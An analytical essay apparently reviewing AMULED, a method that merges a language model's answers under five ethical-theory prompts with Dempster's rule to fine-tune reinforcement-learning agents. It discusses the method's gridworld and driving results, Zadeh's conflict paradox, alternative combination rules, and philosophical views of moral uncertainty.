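The credibility weight removes almost all of the dissenting prompt's influence, and the fifth power then gives the remaining agreement the weight of five agreeing prompts. If the four agreeing prompts shared one guess and the fifth was independent, the correct odds would be 4 to 4, or 50% for each action, but AMULED would give braking 99.7%.

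The power also depends on how many prompts the designer writes. If the designer splits each family in two, say into act and rule versions, and the ten answers have the same weighted average as the five did, the power rises from 5 to 10. In the (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) example, the system's certainty in the top action then rises from 92% to over 99%, only because the categories are finer.

This effect is strong, though that is easy to miss. In an example of a car that might hit a pedestrian, Dubey and colleagues give rewards of 0.7 for swerving left, 0.6 for braking hard and 0.3 for going straight. Those add up to 1.6, but the formula's rewards always add up to 1. If the averages were in the same proportions as these rewards, the formula would give about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01.

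Engineers tend to treat the sharpening as an improvement. Xiao tests a related method on a motor whose fault is already known, and counts it as a success that belief in the right fault is 64%, up from 59% under an earlier method. But any rule that pushes the favourite towards 100% will look better on a single case where the favourite is correct. You would need many cases, including some where the favourite is wrong, to see whether the extra confidence is justified.

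### What happened in the two test worlds

In the milk world, the robot starts in one corner of an 8 × 8 grid and the milk is in the opposite corner, at least 14 steps away. The room also contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones. When the robot moves onto a baby's square, it calms a crying baby but wakes a sleeping one. In the driving world, the agent drives on a five-lane road for 300 time steps, faster than the traffic around it. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic, which it does by driving through their positions.

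Dubey and colleagues first trained a base agent on the main goal alone, meaning a short route or no collisions. They then fine-tuned copies of it with different ethical rewards. The agent with the hand-written reward is an exception, since it learned the main goal and the ethical goals together from the start. They ran each version 50 times, and these are the averages:

| Ethical reward | Steps to milk | Crying babies calmed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Grandmothers rescued |
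|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base agent) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Written by hand | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| "Human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| Consequentialist prompt | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Deontologist prompt | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| Virtue prompt | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 74.5 | 14.7 |
| Care prompt | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
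| Social justice prompt | 16.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 68.0 | 14.3 |
| "Moral agent" prompt | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 53.8 | 9.2 |
| Five prompts, majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 13.5 |
| Five prompts, maximum | 14.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Five prompts, mean | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |
| Five prompts, AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

AMULED clearly helps here. Compared with the base agent, it wakes 0.6 sleeping babies instead of 3.8 and rescues more than twice as many grandmothers, though it has one more collision per run and changes lanes much more often. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a rescue is worth, which is useful because those points can be hard to set well. The hand-written reward worked almost perfectly in the milk world, but in the driving world, where it gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying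 in lane, the agent crashed 12.5 times per run.

The "human" feedback comes from a program that gives a higher probability to actions serving the ethical goals. No humans took part, so the comparison with it means less than it seems to. Dubey and colleagues explain this, but they also use the program as a proxy for the right answer when they judge how ethical AMULED is. Rescuing 38% more grandmothers than this baseline is therefore a win over a simple program. The abstract also reports a path to the milk that is 5.1% longer, but the results show one about 5% shorter than the baseline's, at 14.2 steps against 14.9.

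The single-theory runs show that the line of credences affects the model's answers, since the prompts don't all produce the same behavior. The five agents differ from one another, and an agent trained with the plain instruction to act morally woke 3.0 sleeping babies, far more than any agent trained with a named theory.

It is less clear that the differences come from the theories. The consequentialist agent rarely changes lanes, rescues the fewest grandmothers and has the most collisions of the five. Under consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best results, so an agent that followed it well would be unlikely to do worst on both rescues and collisions. The agent's behavior seems to reflect how GPT-4o-mini interprets consequentialism.

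In the driving world, the five single-theory agents averaged between 3.5 and 8.7 collisions, and AMULED, which merges the prompts' answers, had 2.0. This is the best evidence in the experiments that the prompts make partly different mistakes, since merging could hardly help if all five always failed together. But an agent using the plain mean of the answers also had 2.0 collisions. It changed lanes significantly less often than AMULED, and the difference in rescues wasn't statistically significant. So merging didn't need Dempster's rule to help in this world. In the milk world, AMULED did better than the mean, calming 4.9 crying babies against 4.0 and waking 0.6 sleeping babies against 1.5. The care prompt alone did as well as AMULED there.

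Dubey and colleagues conclude that their rule handles conflicting moral signals better than voting or averaging and performs best overall on most measures. In the milk world, that is a fair description of how the rule compares with averaging. But none of its differences from majority vote there were significant, and voting doesn't need any theory of evidence.

### How hard the reward pulls

The merging rules also differ in how large a difference they make between the rewards for two actions, and that matters because of how the fine-tuning works. The original rewards for reaching the milk or avoiding a crash disappear at this stage. The agent instead receives the ethical reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from the base agent:

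$$r(a) - \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the new agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base agent's policy. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. $\lambda_{KL}$ sets how heavily the reward penalizes this divergence, and AMULED uses 2.5.

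For a single decision taken by itself, a standard calculation gives the best policy:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda_{KL}}.$$

The ethical reward therefore multiplies the odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\lambda_{KL}}$. With the plain average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reward, the gap between the top two actions is 0.2, and the odds of choosing the first over the second rise by 8%. With the sharpened version, the gap is 0.85 and the odds rise by 40%. These effects build up over a run, since a move also affects which rewards the agent can collect later.

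So sharpening has much the same effect as a weaker penalty. You could get that 40% from the plain average by lowering $\lambda_{KL}$ from 2.5 to about 0.6. This makes it hard to tell whether AMULED did better than the mean in the milk world because it judged actions better or because it pushed the agent harder. The mean agent does look as if it got a weaker push, since its result in all six columns of the table equals the base agent's or AMULED's, or lies between them.

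This can't be the whole explanation, because the maximum rule usually gives flatter rewards and still did as well as AMULED in the milk world. A fairer comparison would tune $\lambda_{KL}$ separately for each rule. Dubey and colleagues chose 2.5 after trying a range of values, but they don't report doing this for the other merging rules.

A defender of AMULED could reply that a reward only has to produce good behaviour, not be an accurate probability, so the fifth power might just be a convenient way to strengthen the signal. That is reasonable, but a defender who says this can no longer claim that the sensors' independence justifies the number. The strength of the signal would also still depend on the number of prompts, when the designer could choose it directly.

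Using the fifth power for this also has a drawback. A weighted average of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes more than 0.999 for the top action, and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes 0.92, which is hardly different. The agent gets almost the same reward whether the prompts strongly favoured an action or were nearly split, so it has little reason to be more careful in the second case. Lowering the penalty would have kept that difference.

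### Do the five prompts fail together?

Dubey and colleagues describe one mistake that all five prompts might share. In the milk world, GPT-4o-mini sometimes writes that a sleeping baby is to the right and that waking the baby would go against the model's moral goals. It still moves the robot right because that brings the robot closer to the milk, even though moving up would have brought it just as close without waking anyone.

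This mistake doesn't depend on an ethical theory. The model identifies what it ought to avoid but fails to work out how to avoid it on a grid, so it could easily wake the same baby whether prompted as a virtue ethicist or a deontologist. When the researchers gave a similar prompt to the larger GPT-4o, it handled the spatial layout better. Newer models may therefore not make this particular mistake, though their answers under different theories could still share others.

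The results don't establish how often the prompts failed together. In the milk world, agents trained with the best merging rule woke 0.5 sleeping babies, hardly fewer than the 0.6 with the best single prompt, as you would expect if the prompts shared most of the remaining errors. In the driving world, merging led to far fewer collisions than any single prompt did, which is consistent with many of the errors being different. Both results also depend on how the agents learned from the rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about the prompts.

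Another hint comes from Dubey and colleagues' repeat of the whole five-prompt procedure with Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The average number of collisions ranged from 2.0 to 16.1 across the four models, and from 3.5 to 8.7 across the five theories voiced by GPT-4o-mini. The number of sleeping babies woken also varied more across models (0.6 to 2.8) than across theories (0.6 to 1.2), but rescues varied more across theories (6.9 to 14.7) than across models (12.2 to 13.7). On most of the measures, then, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of theory, and within AMULED all five prompts use the same model.

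The 50 runs of each version don't help answer this question. Each run uses a different random seed for training, but the judge is the same model at temperature 0, so it gives nearly the same answer to the same scene every time. If it misjudges a position on the grid, it will do so in all 50 runs, and the error bars won't show the mistake.

The dependence would be easy to measure in the milk world, because a short program can list which moves wake a baby from each position of the robot. You could run all five prompts on every position and compare how often their answers favour a bad move together with how often they would if their mistakes were unrelated. The same answers would show whether actions that AMULED gives 92% are good moves 92% of the time. Dubey and colleagues don't report either test. They plan to have people and ethicists rate the system's decisions, and for now they recommend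 it only for routine, low-stakes uses such as kitchen robots.

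## What goes wrong when the theories sharply disagree?

Designers use several theories because the theories sometimes disagree. When they disagree sharply, Dempster's rule, which multiplies the answers, can give its full support to an action that every prompt rates as almost certainly wrong. This second problem is separate from shared errors and would remain even if every prompt ran on its own model.

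### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Lotfi Zadeh raised the problem in a 1979 memo and came back to the theory in the 1980s, among other places in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, give his example in the following form. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor gives meningitis 99% and a tumour 1%. The second gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. Multiplying their masses gives four products:

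| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict $K$ is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by $1-K$, which is also 0.0001. The tumour therefore gets a belief of 1, which means certainty, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. As Dezert and Smarandache say, no rational surgeon would operate on that basis.

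Suppose a home-care robot looks after a woman who refuses to take her heart pills. It can stir them into her soup (A), respect her refusal (B), or lock the front door until she swallows them (C). Prompted as a consequentialist, the language model assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to C. Prompted as a deontologist, it assigns 0.99 to B and 0.01 to C. Dempster's rule combines these into a belief of 1 for C. The product of experts gives the same result because all the mass is on single actions. If that number is the reward, the robot gets the maximum for locking her in.

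### A zero can't be outvoted

The result depends entirely on the two zeros, the consequentialist's for B and the deontologist's for A. Suppose each prompt gives 0.001 to the other's favourite instead, and takes it from the 0.99. The answers are then (0.989, 0.001, 0.01) and (0.001, 0.989, 0.01), and the products are

$$0.000989 : 0.000989 : 0.0001.$$

After rescaling, A and B get 48% each and C gets about 5%. Other small numbers in place of the zeros give other answers:

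| Number in place of each zero | Combined probability of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 34% |
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% |

When probabilities are multiplied together, a single zero makes the result zero. If four prompts give A a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives it 0, A ends up with 0, and no later evidence can raise it. Bayesian updating has the same problem, and the usual advice, known as Cromwell's rule, is to reserve a probability of 0 for things that are logically impossible.

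This is a practical problem with language models. A model gives every possible next word some positive probability, but when a prompt asks for the probabilities of several actions, the model writes them as text, often with only one or two decimals, and can easily write "0.0". That could mean that the theory forbids the action, that the action merely looks bad, or that the model's reasoning never got to it. Multiplying the theories' probabilities rules out the action in all three cases.

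A programmer could replace every zero with a small positive number, but the table shows that the choice of number would then decide what the robot does. With 0.01 it ignores C, and with 0.00001 it locks the door. It is hard to see a moral or statistical reason for preferring one number to the other.

A zero can also cancel another source's effect. Suppose one prompt puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on "A or B", while a second puts 0.7 on C and 0.3 on "A or B". Everything the second prompt assigned to C contradicts the first, so the rule discards it. Rescaling what remains gives 0.9 and 0.1 again, so the second prompt has no effect on the result. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticises the rule for such "dictatorial power".

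*Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* notes that results can become unstable even when $K$ is close to 1 but not equal to it, because dividing by a very small number magnifies rounding errors.

### When the sizes of the numbers stop mattering

Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache, who developed a rival theory of evidence, collected families of cases like Zadeh's. In the simplest family, Dempster's rule gives no answer. If one source is certain of A and the other is certain of B, $K$ is 1 and the rule divides zero by zero. This can happen even when neither source is certain. For example, with four possible answers, the reports (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8) also contradict each other completely.

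When all the probability mass is on single answers, the rule breaks down if every answer gets a zero from at least one source. With five theory prompts and three actions, this happens if each action faces an absolute objection from just one prompt. People often describe a moral dilemma as a situation where there is an absolute objection to every option.

The second family generalises the two doctors. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be any numbers between 0 and 1, and let the reports be

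$$(1-\varepsilon_1,\; 0,\; \varepsilon_1) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,\; 1-\varepsilon_2,\; \varepsilon_2).$$

Dempster's rule always gives the third answer a belief of 1, whether the sources gave it 1% or 50%. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as harder to accept than Zadeh's original example, because the output no longer depends on the sizes of the inputs.

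Putting mass on sets of answers doesn't necessarily help. Another of Dezert and Smarandache's cases has four possible answers. The first source puts 0.99 on A and 0.01 on "C or D", and the second puts 0.98 on B and 0.02 on "C or D". The rule then assigns all the mass to "C or D", which both sources had nearly ruled out.

The same thing can happen when the sources agree. Suppose both doctors give a tumour 99%, but the first gives the remaining 1% to meningitis and the second gives it to concussion. $K$ is only about 0.02, but the rule still raises the tumour from 99% to exactly 100%, because each doctor gives zero to the other's alternative. The tumour diagnosis is probably right, but neither doctor was certain of it, and now no later test result could change it.

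So an alarm that goes off when $K$ is high would miss this case. Dezert and Smarandache also object that any threshold for such an alarm is arbitrary. If the limit is 0.70, you accept a result with a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with 0.7001, and there is no theoretical reason to put the limit there.

### Could C be the right answer?

Defenders of Dempster's rule are clearly right in some situations. Suppose the first doctor ran a test that can't miss a concussion, and it was negative. The second did the same for meningitis. Only a tumour is left, however unlikely each doctor thought it was before hearing from the other, so certainty is the correct answer. The sizes of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ don't matter because the evidence has eliminated every other possibility.

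Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, report a general form of this defence, that the rule gives valid results if you respect its conditions and model the problem well. They find it unconvincing because the conditions are so hard to meet in practice. For example, nobody can look up how reliable an expert is on a kind of problem that has never come up before.

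The defence looks even weaker for theory prompts. The doctor's negative test rules out concussion, but the consequentialist prompt's zero for B means at most that B is wrong *if consequentialism is true*, since the model was instructed to assume that it is. The zero therefore doesn't rule out B for someone who is unsure about consequentialism.

#### Were the inputs badly modelled?

In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that the fault lies with Zadeh's inputs rather than with Dempster's rule, because the inputs ignore that doctors make mistakes and that a patient can have two conditions at once. A standard way to allow for mistakes is *discounting*, which moves some of a source's mass to "don't know". If you think there is a 1% chance that a doctor's report is worthless, you multiply all the doctor's masses by 0.99 and add 0.01 to "don't know". Doing this for both doctors before applying the rule gives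 meningitis and concussion 49% each and lowers the tumour from 100% to 1.5%.

The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for statistical software, remodels the case, citing Haenni. In the new model, meningitis and concussion each keep a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumour has a plausibility of about 0.02.

Dezert and Smarandache reply in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a different problem, because Zadeh stipulated that the diseases exclude each other and that the doctors are reliable. If you doubt that diseases are exclusive, you can replace them with outcomes that are, such as the remainder (0, 1 or 2) when you divide a whole number by 3. Dezert and Smarandache also ask why Haenni discounted the doctors by 20% and not by 15% or 22%.

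The exact percentage hardly matters, though, because the belief in a tumour is about 0.9% with any of those three discounts. Dezert and Smarandache are right that this changes Zadeh's example, but Haenni's version seems a better guide to what to do with two real doctors. It is also a better guide for theory prompts, since nobody has reason to treat their answers as infallible. AMULED can't use Haenni's version because its prompts don't let the model put any mass on "don't know".

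Zadeh himself blamed the rescaling. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, propose a test for whether two reports should be combined. The test uses a table with a row for each of many cases and a column for each source. Each source's report determines how often each entry appears in its column. You may combine the reports only if you can arrange the table so that the two entries in every row are compatible. The doctors fail this test because "meningitis" fills 99% of the first column and the second doctor's report contains nothing compatible with it.

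This would prevent the false diagnosis, but it is extremely strict. When all the mass is on single answers, entries are compatible only if they are identical, so only identical reports pass. Two prompts that assigned 80% and 79% to the same action would fail.

#### Are the numbers preferences?

C makes good sense on another reading. Suppose two friends are choosing dinner. One wants sushi, would put up with pizza and refuses to eat curry. The other wants curry, would put up with pizza and refuses to eat sushi. They should have pizza, even though it is nobody's favourite. Here a zero means a refusal, and a combined value of 1 means that pizza is the only option acceptable to both, not that it is certainly the best dinner.

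Suppose the robot's option C is to phone the woman's daughter. A consequentialist might prefer the soup, and a Kantian might prefer to leave her alone, but both could accept the phone call. The rule selects the call, which seems a good outcome.

A probability of 0.01 could describe either the phone call or the locked door. For the phone call, it means the action is acceptable but not the first choice. For the locked door, it means the action is terrible but wasn't given a zero. A designer who wants a compromise would do better to ask directly which actions each theory forbids, but would then have to stop claiming that the combined number is the probability that the action is right. Independence would no longer matter in the same way, because a refusal isn't evidence, but the high number wouldn't be evidence either.

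### The same conflict under other rules

Engineers have proposed many other rules that deal with conflict differently. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, connects the rules to different assumptions about where the conflict came from, and recommends choosing a rule by deciding which assumption fits. These are some of the best known:

- **Yager's rule** assumes that the conflict comes from ignorance, so it moves all of $K$ to "don't know".
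- **Dubois and Prade's rule** assumes that when two sources contradict each other, at least one is right. If one says A and the other says B, their product goes to "A or B".
- **Smets's rule** leaves $K$ on the empty set, which stands for an answer that nobody put on the list. This is called an *open world*.
- **Proportional conflict redistribution**, by Smarandache and Dezert, gives each contradictory product back to the answers that produced it, in proportion to their masses.
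- **Averaging first**, as Murphy and Xiao do, merges the reports into one before any multiplication.

The redistribution rule handles each contradictory pair separately. If one source puts mass $x$ on an answer and the other puts mass $y$ on an answer that contradicts it, the rule splits their product $xy$ into

$$xy \cdot \frac{x}{x+y} \quad \text{and} \quad xy \cdot \frac{y}{x+y}.$$

The first part goes to the first source's answer and the second part to the second source's. Each answer also keeps whatever it gets from compatible pairs, without rescaling. In the robot example, the product for A against B is 0.9801, which is split equally because both actions had 0.99. The product for A against C is 0.0099, which is split 99 to 1 in A's favor.

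Here is what each rule does with the two original answers, (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.99, 0.01):

| Rule | A | B | C | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | "don't know" 0.9999 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | "A or B" 0.9801, "A or C" 0.0099, "B or C" 0.0099 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | "none of these" 0.9999 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |
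| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |
| Average, then combined with itself | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none |

All the alternatives avoid the false certainty about C, but they suit different uses. Yager's rule gives the robot almost no guidance, which is reasonable if it can ask a person. Dubois and Prade's rule gives it reason to avoid the locked door but no reason to prefer either of the other two actions. The last three rules produce numbers that could be used directly as a reward, although A and B are tied.

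Smets's result is interesting for the robot because the best action may well be one the designer left off the list, such as the phone call. But the paradox returns when the robot has to choose. To make decisions, Smets converts masses into probabilities by dividing by one minus the mass on the empty set, so C again gets a probability of 0.0001/0.0001, or 1. Martin says this hides the conflict until the end.

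The mass on the empty set can also build up until new evidence has no effect. In an example from Dezert and Smarandache, the first source gives A 0.4 and C 0.6, the second gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, and the third gives B 0.8 and C 0.2. No answer has support from all three, so all the mass goes to the empty set and stays there whatever a fourth source reports.

The sources may be answering different questions. In *An introduction to DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache (2009) imagine two professors who assess a student. One says "very good" and is thinking of mathematics, while the other says "very bad" and is thinking of English. They make the general point that what is good for one person can be bad for another, so conflict doesn't prove that anyone is unreliable. This example fits ethical theories better than a broken sensor does. If "right" means producing the best results in one prompt and respecting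 a duty in another, opposite verdicts can both be correct answers to the questions the model received.

Evidence about which rule works best is limited. Florea and colleagues simulated 25 sensor reports about a military target, 30% of them false on average, with 135 possible targets. Dempster's rule and three alternatives all identified the right one. Dempster's rule put almost all the probability on it, while the alternatives left a good deal on a very similar target. Florea and colleagues preferred the alternatives' results. But the simulation drew the reports independently, so at least some of the extra confidence from Dempster's rule was justified, and one simulated target isn't enough to show how much.

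### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes the paradox because a zero no longer acts as a veto. It lowers the average, but the other reports can still raise it. Smarandache and Dezert's *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* presents Murphy's rule as only an average, and in that form the rule also passes the test for copies.

Murphy's full method and Xiao's then combine the average with itself, as AMULED does. With two opposed prompts this looks harmless, because A and B stay tied. But suppose the designer adds a third prompt, for another kind of consequentialism, and the model repeats its first consequentialist answer exactly. The plain average becomes (0.66, 0.33, 0.01). Combining it with itself twice cubes each number, and after rescaling, A has 0.89.

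Xiao's weights make this worse, because the two identical answers raise each other's weight. Each gets 40%, and the deontologist's answer gets 20%. The weighted average favours A over B by 4 to 1, cubing that ratio gives 64 to 1, and A ends up with 98%. If the third answer adds nothing to the first, the correct result is still a tie, but the robot would now be confident that it should drug the woman's soup because the designer asked the same side twice.

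A method can handle conflict well and still count copies as independent evidence. Proportional redistribution also does this. If a report assigns 80% to one option and 20% to another, combining it with a copy of itself raises the 80% to about 90%.

These repairs change nothing when the reports don't conflict. Ann and Ben both reported a red light, each with 0.6 on red and 0.4 on "don't know". Their reports don't contradict each other, so $K$ is 0. Yager, Dubois–Prade, Smets and proportional redistribution differ only in where they put $K$, so they all give the same answer as Dempster's rule, 0.84 for red. Murphy's method also gives 0.84. If Ann and Ben got their information from the same newspaper, the right answer is 0.6, and only the plain average gives it among the rules in the table.

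$K$ doesn't show whether sources are independent, either, and it isn't even a good measure of disagreement. Martin points out that identical reports usually have a positive $K$, which grows as you add more copies. Two copies of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a $K$ of 0.62, about twice the 0.30 for Ann and Clara, who said opposite things about the light. Five copies have a $K$ of 0.97. These values are high largely because each report spreads its belief over several answers.

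Martin discusses better measures of disagreement, based on the distance between two reports, which is 0 when they are identical. These solve the measurement problem, but you can't tell from a distance of 0 whether one witness is repeating the other, because two accurate, independent witnesses can also give identical reports.

Disagreement between sources is a useful warning that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They are both right in 64% of cases, disagree in 32%, and are both wrong in 4%. At least one is wrong in 36% of cases, and they disagree in most of those. If the second source only repeats the first, they are both right in 80% of cases and both wrong in 20%. They never disagree, so a rule for handling conflict would never apply, even when both are wrong.

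## Are ethical theories witnesses, rival hypotheses or parties to a bargain?

Ann's report was evidence about the traffic light because she was more likely to say "red" if it was red. It is harder to say what a deontological verdict is evidence of. Philosophers relate ethical theories to the right answer in at least three ways, and each supports a different formula:

- If theories are *rival hypotheses*, at most one of them is true. You average their verdicts, weighting each by your credence in the theory.
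- If they are *fallible witnesses*, each tends to get moral questions right even if none is exactly true. Their agreement is then evidence, and you can multiply as long as their errors are unrelated.
- If they are *parties to a bargain*, each has a claim to influence the decision. You look for a fair settlement, by voting or negotiation.

Designers who multiply verdicts as if they were sensor readings need the theories to be witnesses.

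### At most one theory is true

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat theories as rival hypotheses. If the theories exclude one another, like possible diagnoses of one illness, and your credences $C_i$ in them add up to 1, the probability that an action $a$ is right is

$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \sum_i C_i\, P(a \text{ is right} \mid T_i),$$

where $T_i$ is the claim that theory $i$ is true. This is the law of total probability, and it doesn't require independence. The result is a *linear pool*, which is a weighted average of probabilities.

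Suppose five theories each give an action 80%. The average, weighted by your credence in each theory, is 80% whatever those credences are. Their agreement doesn't raise the average, because at most one of the five theories is true, and the answer is 80% whichever one that is.

Theory prompts already ask for this kind of conditional probability, since each one tells the model to assume that one family of theories is correct.

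Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four views:

| | Only humans matter (40%) | Vertebrates matter too (30%) | All animals matter (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) | Probability it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
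| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

The last column shows the total credence in the views that permit each dinner. Its entries add up to 120% because the rule against pork permits two of the dinners. The linguine is the most likely to be permissible. Multiplying the verdicts would give no answer, because each dinner gets a zero from at least one view.

The average needs a complete list of theories. If you think there is a 10% chance that none of the five is right, you also need a verdict for that 10%. The average also can't correct a shared mistake, though it doesn't make you more confident in it.

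### How much is at stake

If Kira orders the linguine because it is the dish most likely to be permissible, she is following a rule that MacAskill and colleagues call *My Favorite Option*. They reject the rule because it ignores how seriously wrong an action might be.

In one of their cases, Susan has to decide how to use a medicine, and she is split 50:50 on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. So A and C each have a 50% chance of being right, and B has no chance. B still seems the sensible choice, because it avoids the risk of doing something extremely wrong.

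To get this answer, you average the strength of the reasons for each action instead of the probability that it is right. MacAskill and colleagues call this strength *choiceworthiness*. If $W_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ according to theory $i$, you choose the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\, W_i(a).$$

If a slight wrong counts as −1 and an extreme wrong as −100, B scores −1 and the other two options score −50. These scores are again weighted averages, which don't require the theories to be independent, but now a theory with low credence can determine the outcome if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

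Peter Singer argued that failing to give money to save a distant child is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Suppose the choice matters ten times as much if he is right as if he is wrong. On MacAskill and colleagues' rough calculation, you should then give if you have about 10% credence in his view. If it matters a hundred times as much, about 1% is enough.

The difficulty is finding a common scale. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but it isn't clear whether killing is a more serious wrong under the first theory than refusing to kill is under the second. Some theories don't even have a scale of their own. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as ranking murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without any measure of how much worse.

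Another problem is *fanaticism*. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human. Even a tiny credence in that theory could dominate your decisions.

The probabilities AMULED gets from its prompts can't represent stakes, because 0.01 could stand for either the home-care robot's phone call or its locked door.

### Witnesses to the same truth

An ethical theory treated as a witness can be useful without being perfect, whereas one treated as a rival hypothesis matters only if it is true. Newton's physics, for example, is false but gives the right answer to most engineering questions. On the witness reading, a theory is reliable if its verdicts are correct in most cases, and two theories are conditionally independent if their mistakes fall on unrelated cases.

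Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) contains the best-known argument that rival theories agree. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, the book's central claim is that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Contractualism judges them by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared the three theories to climbers going up the same mountain on different sides. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, say he aims to show that the theories are compatible and "mutually supporting".

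Parfit tries to derive the agreement between Kantian ethics and rule consequentialism, by arguing that a suitably revised Kantian principle would lead people to choose the rule-consequentialist principles. If the derivation succeeds, anyone who knows the Kantian verdict already knows the rule-consequentialist one, and hearing it leaves the odds unchanged. So the better Parfit's argument is, the less independent the theories are. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than matching descriptions of a summit from three climbers who have never met. The argument could still remove a reason for doubt, since moral traditions would turn out to disagree less deeply than they seem to.

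*Climb every mountain?* (Ridge, 2009) argues that the derivation is unsound, in part because it relies on a mistaken version of rule consequentialism. The derivation also covers only three theories, in forms that Parfit had revised, and leaves out act consequentialism, virtue ethics and care ethics.

A better argument for the witness reading is that different theories seem to fail in different cases. MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge who can prevent a deadly riot by convicting a man she believes is innocent. A simple utilitarian calculation favours convicting him, and most people think that is a mistake. A strict rule against lying fails in other cases, such as when a lie would save a life.

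Suppose two theories are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and are never both wrong about the same case. They disagree in 40% of cases, and whenever they agree, they are right. If their errors were independent, they would be right only 94% of the time when they agreed.

However, these failures are well known because the theories disagree about them. If all the theories made the same mistake, no disagreement would draw attention to it. Aristotle defended slavery, Kant ranked human races, and Mill thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians. These founders of three different traditions made closely related mistakes about who deserves equal treatment, so a poll of the three would have shown agreement on a serious error. The mistakes seem to have come more from their societies than from their theories, since later Kantians and utilitarians used the same theories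 to condemn those views.

### When models agree because they share an assumption

Biologists have a similar debate about mathematical models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that every manageable model of a population makes some false assumptions. To check that a result doesn't depend on them, Levins recommended using several models that simplify in different ways but share the same biological assumption. Levins called a result *robust* if all the models led to it, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

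For example, three models supported the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One had a few distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of them, and the third represented genes explicitly.

Levins also gave an example where agreement was misleading. In two quite different models, a simple growth equation and a system of many predators and prey, populations that can grow faster end up smaller on average. But both models contained an unintended assumption that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may not be true of real animals. When Levins added a term for outside predators to the simple equation, the result could reverse.

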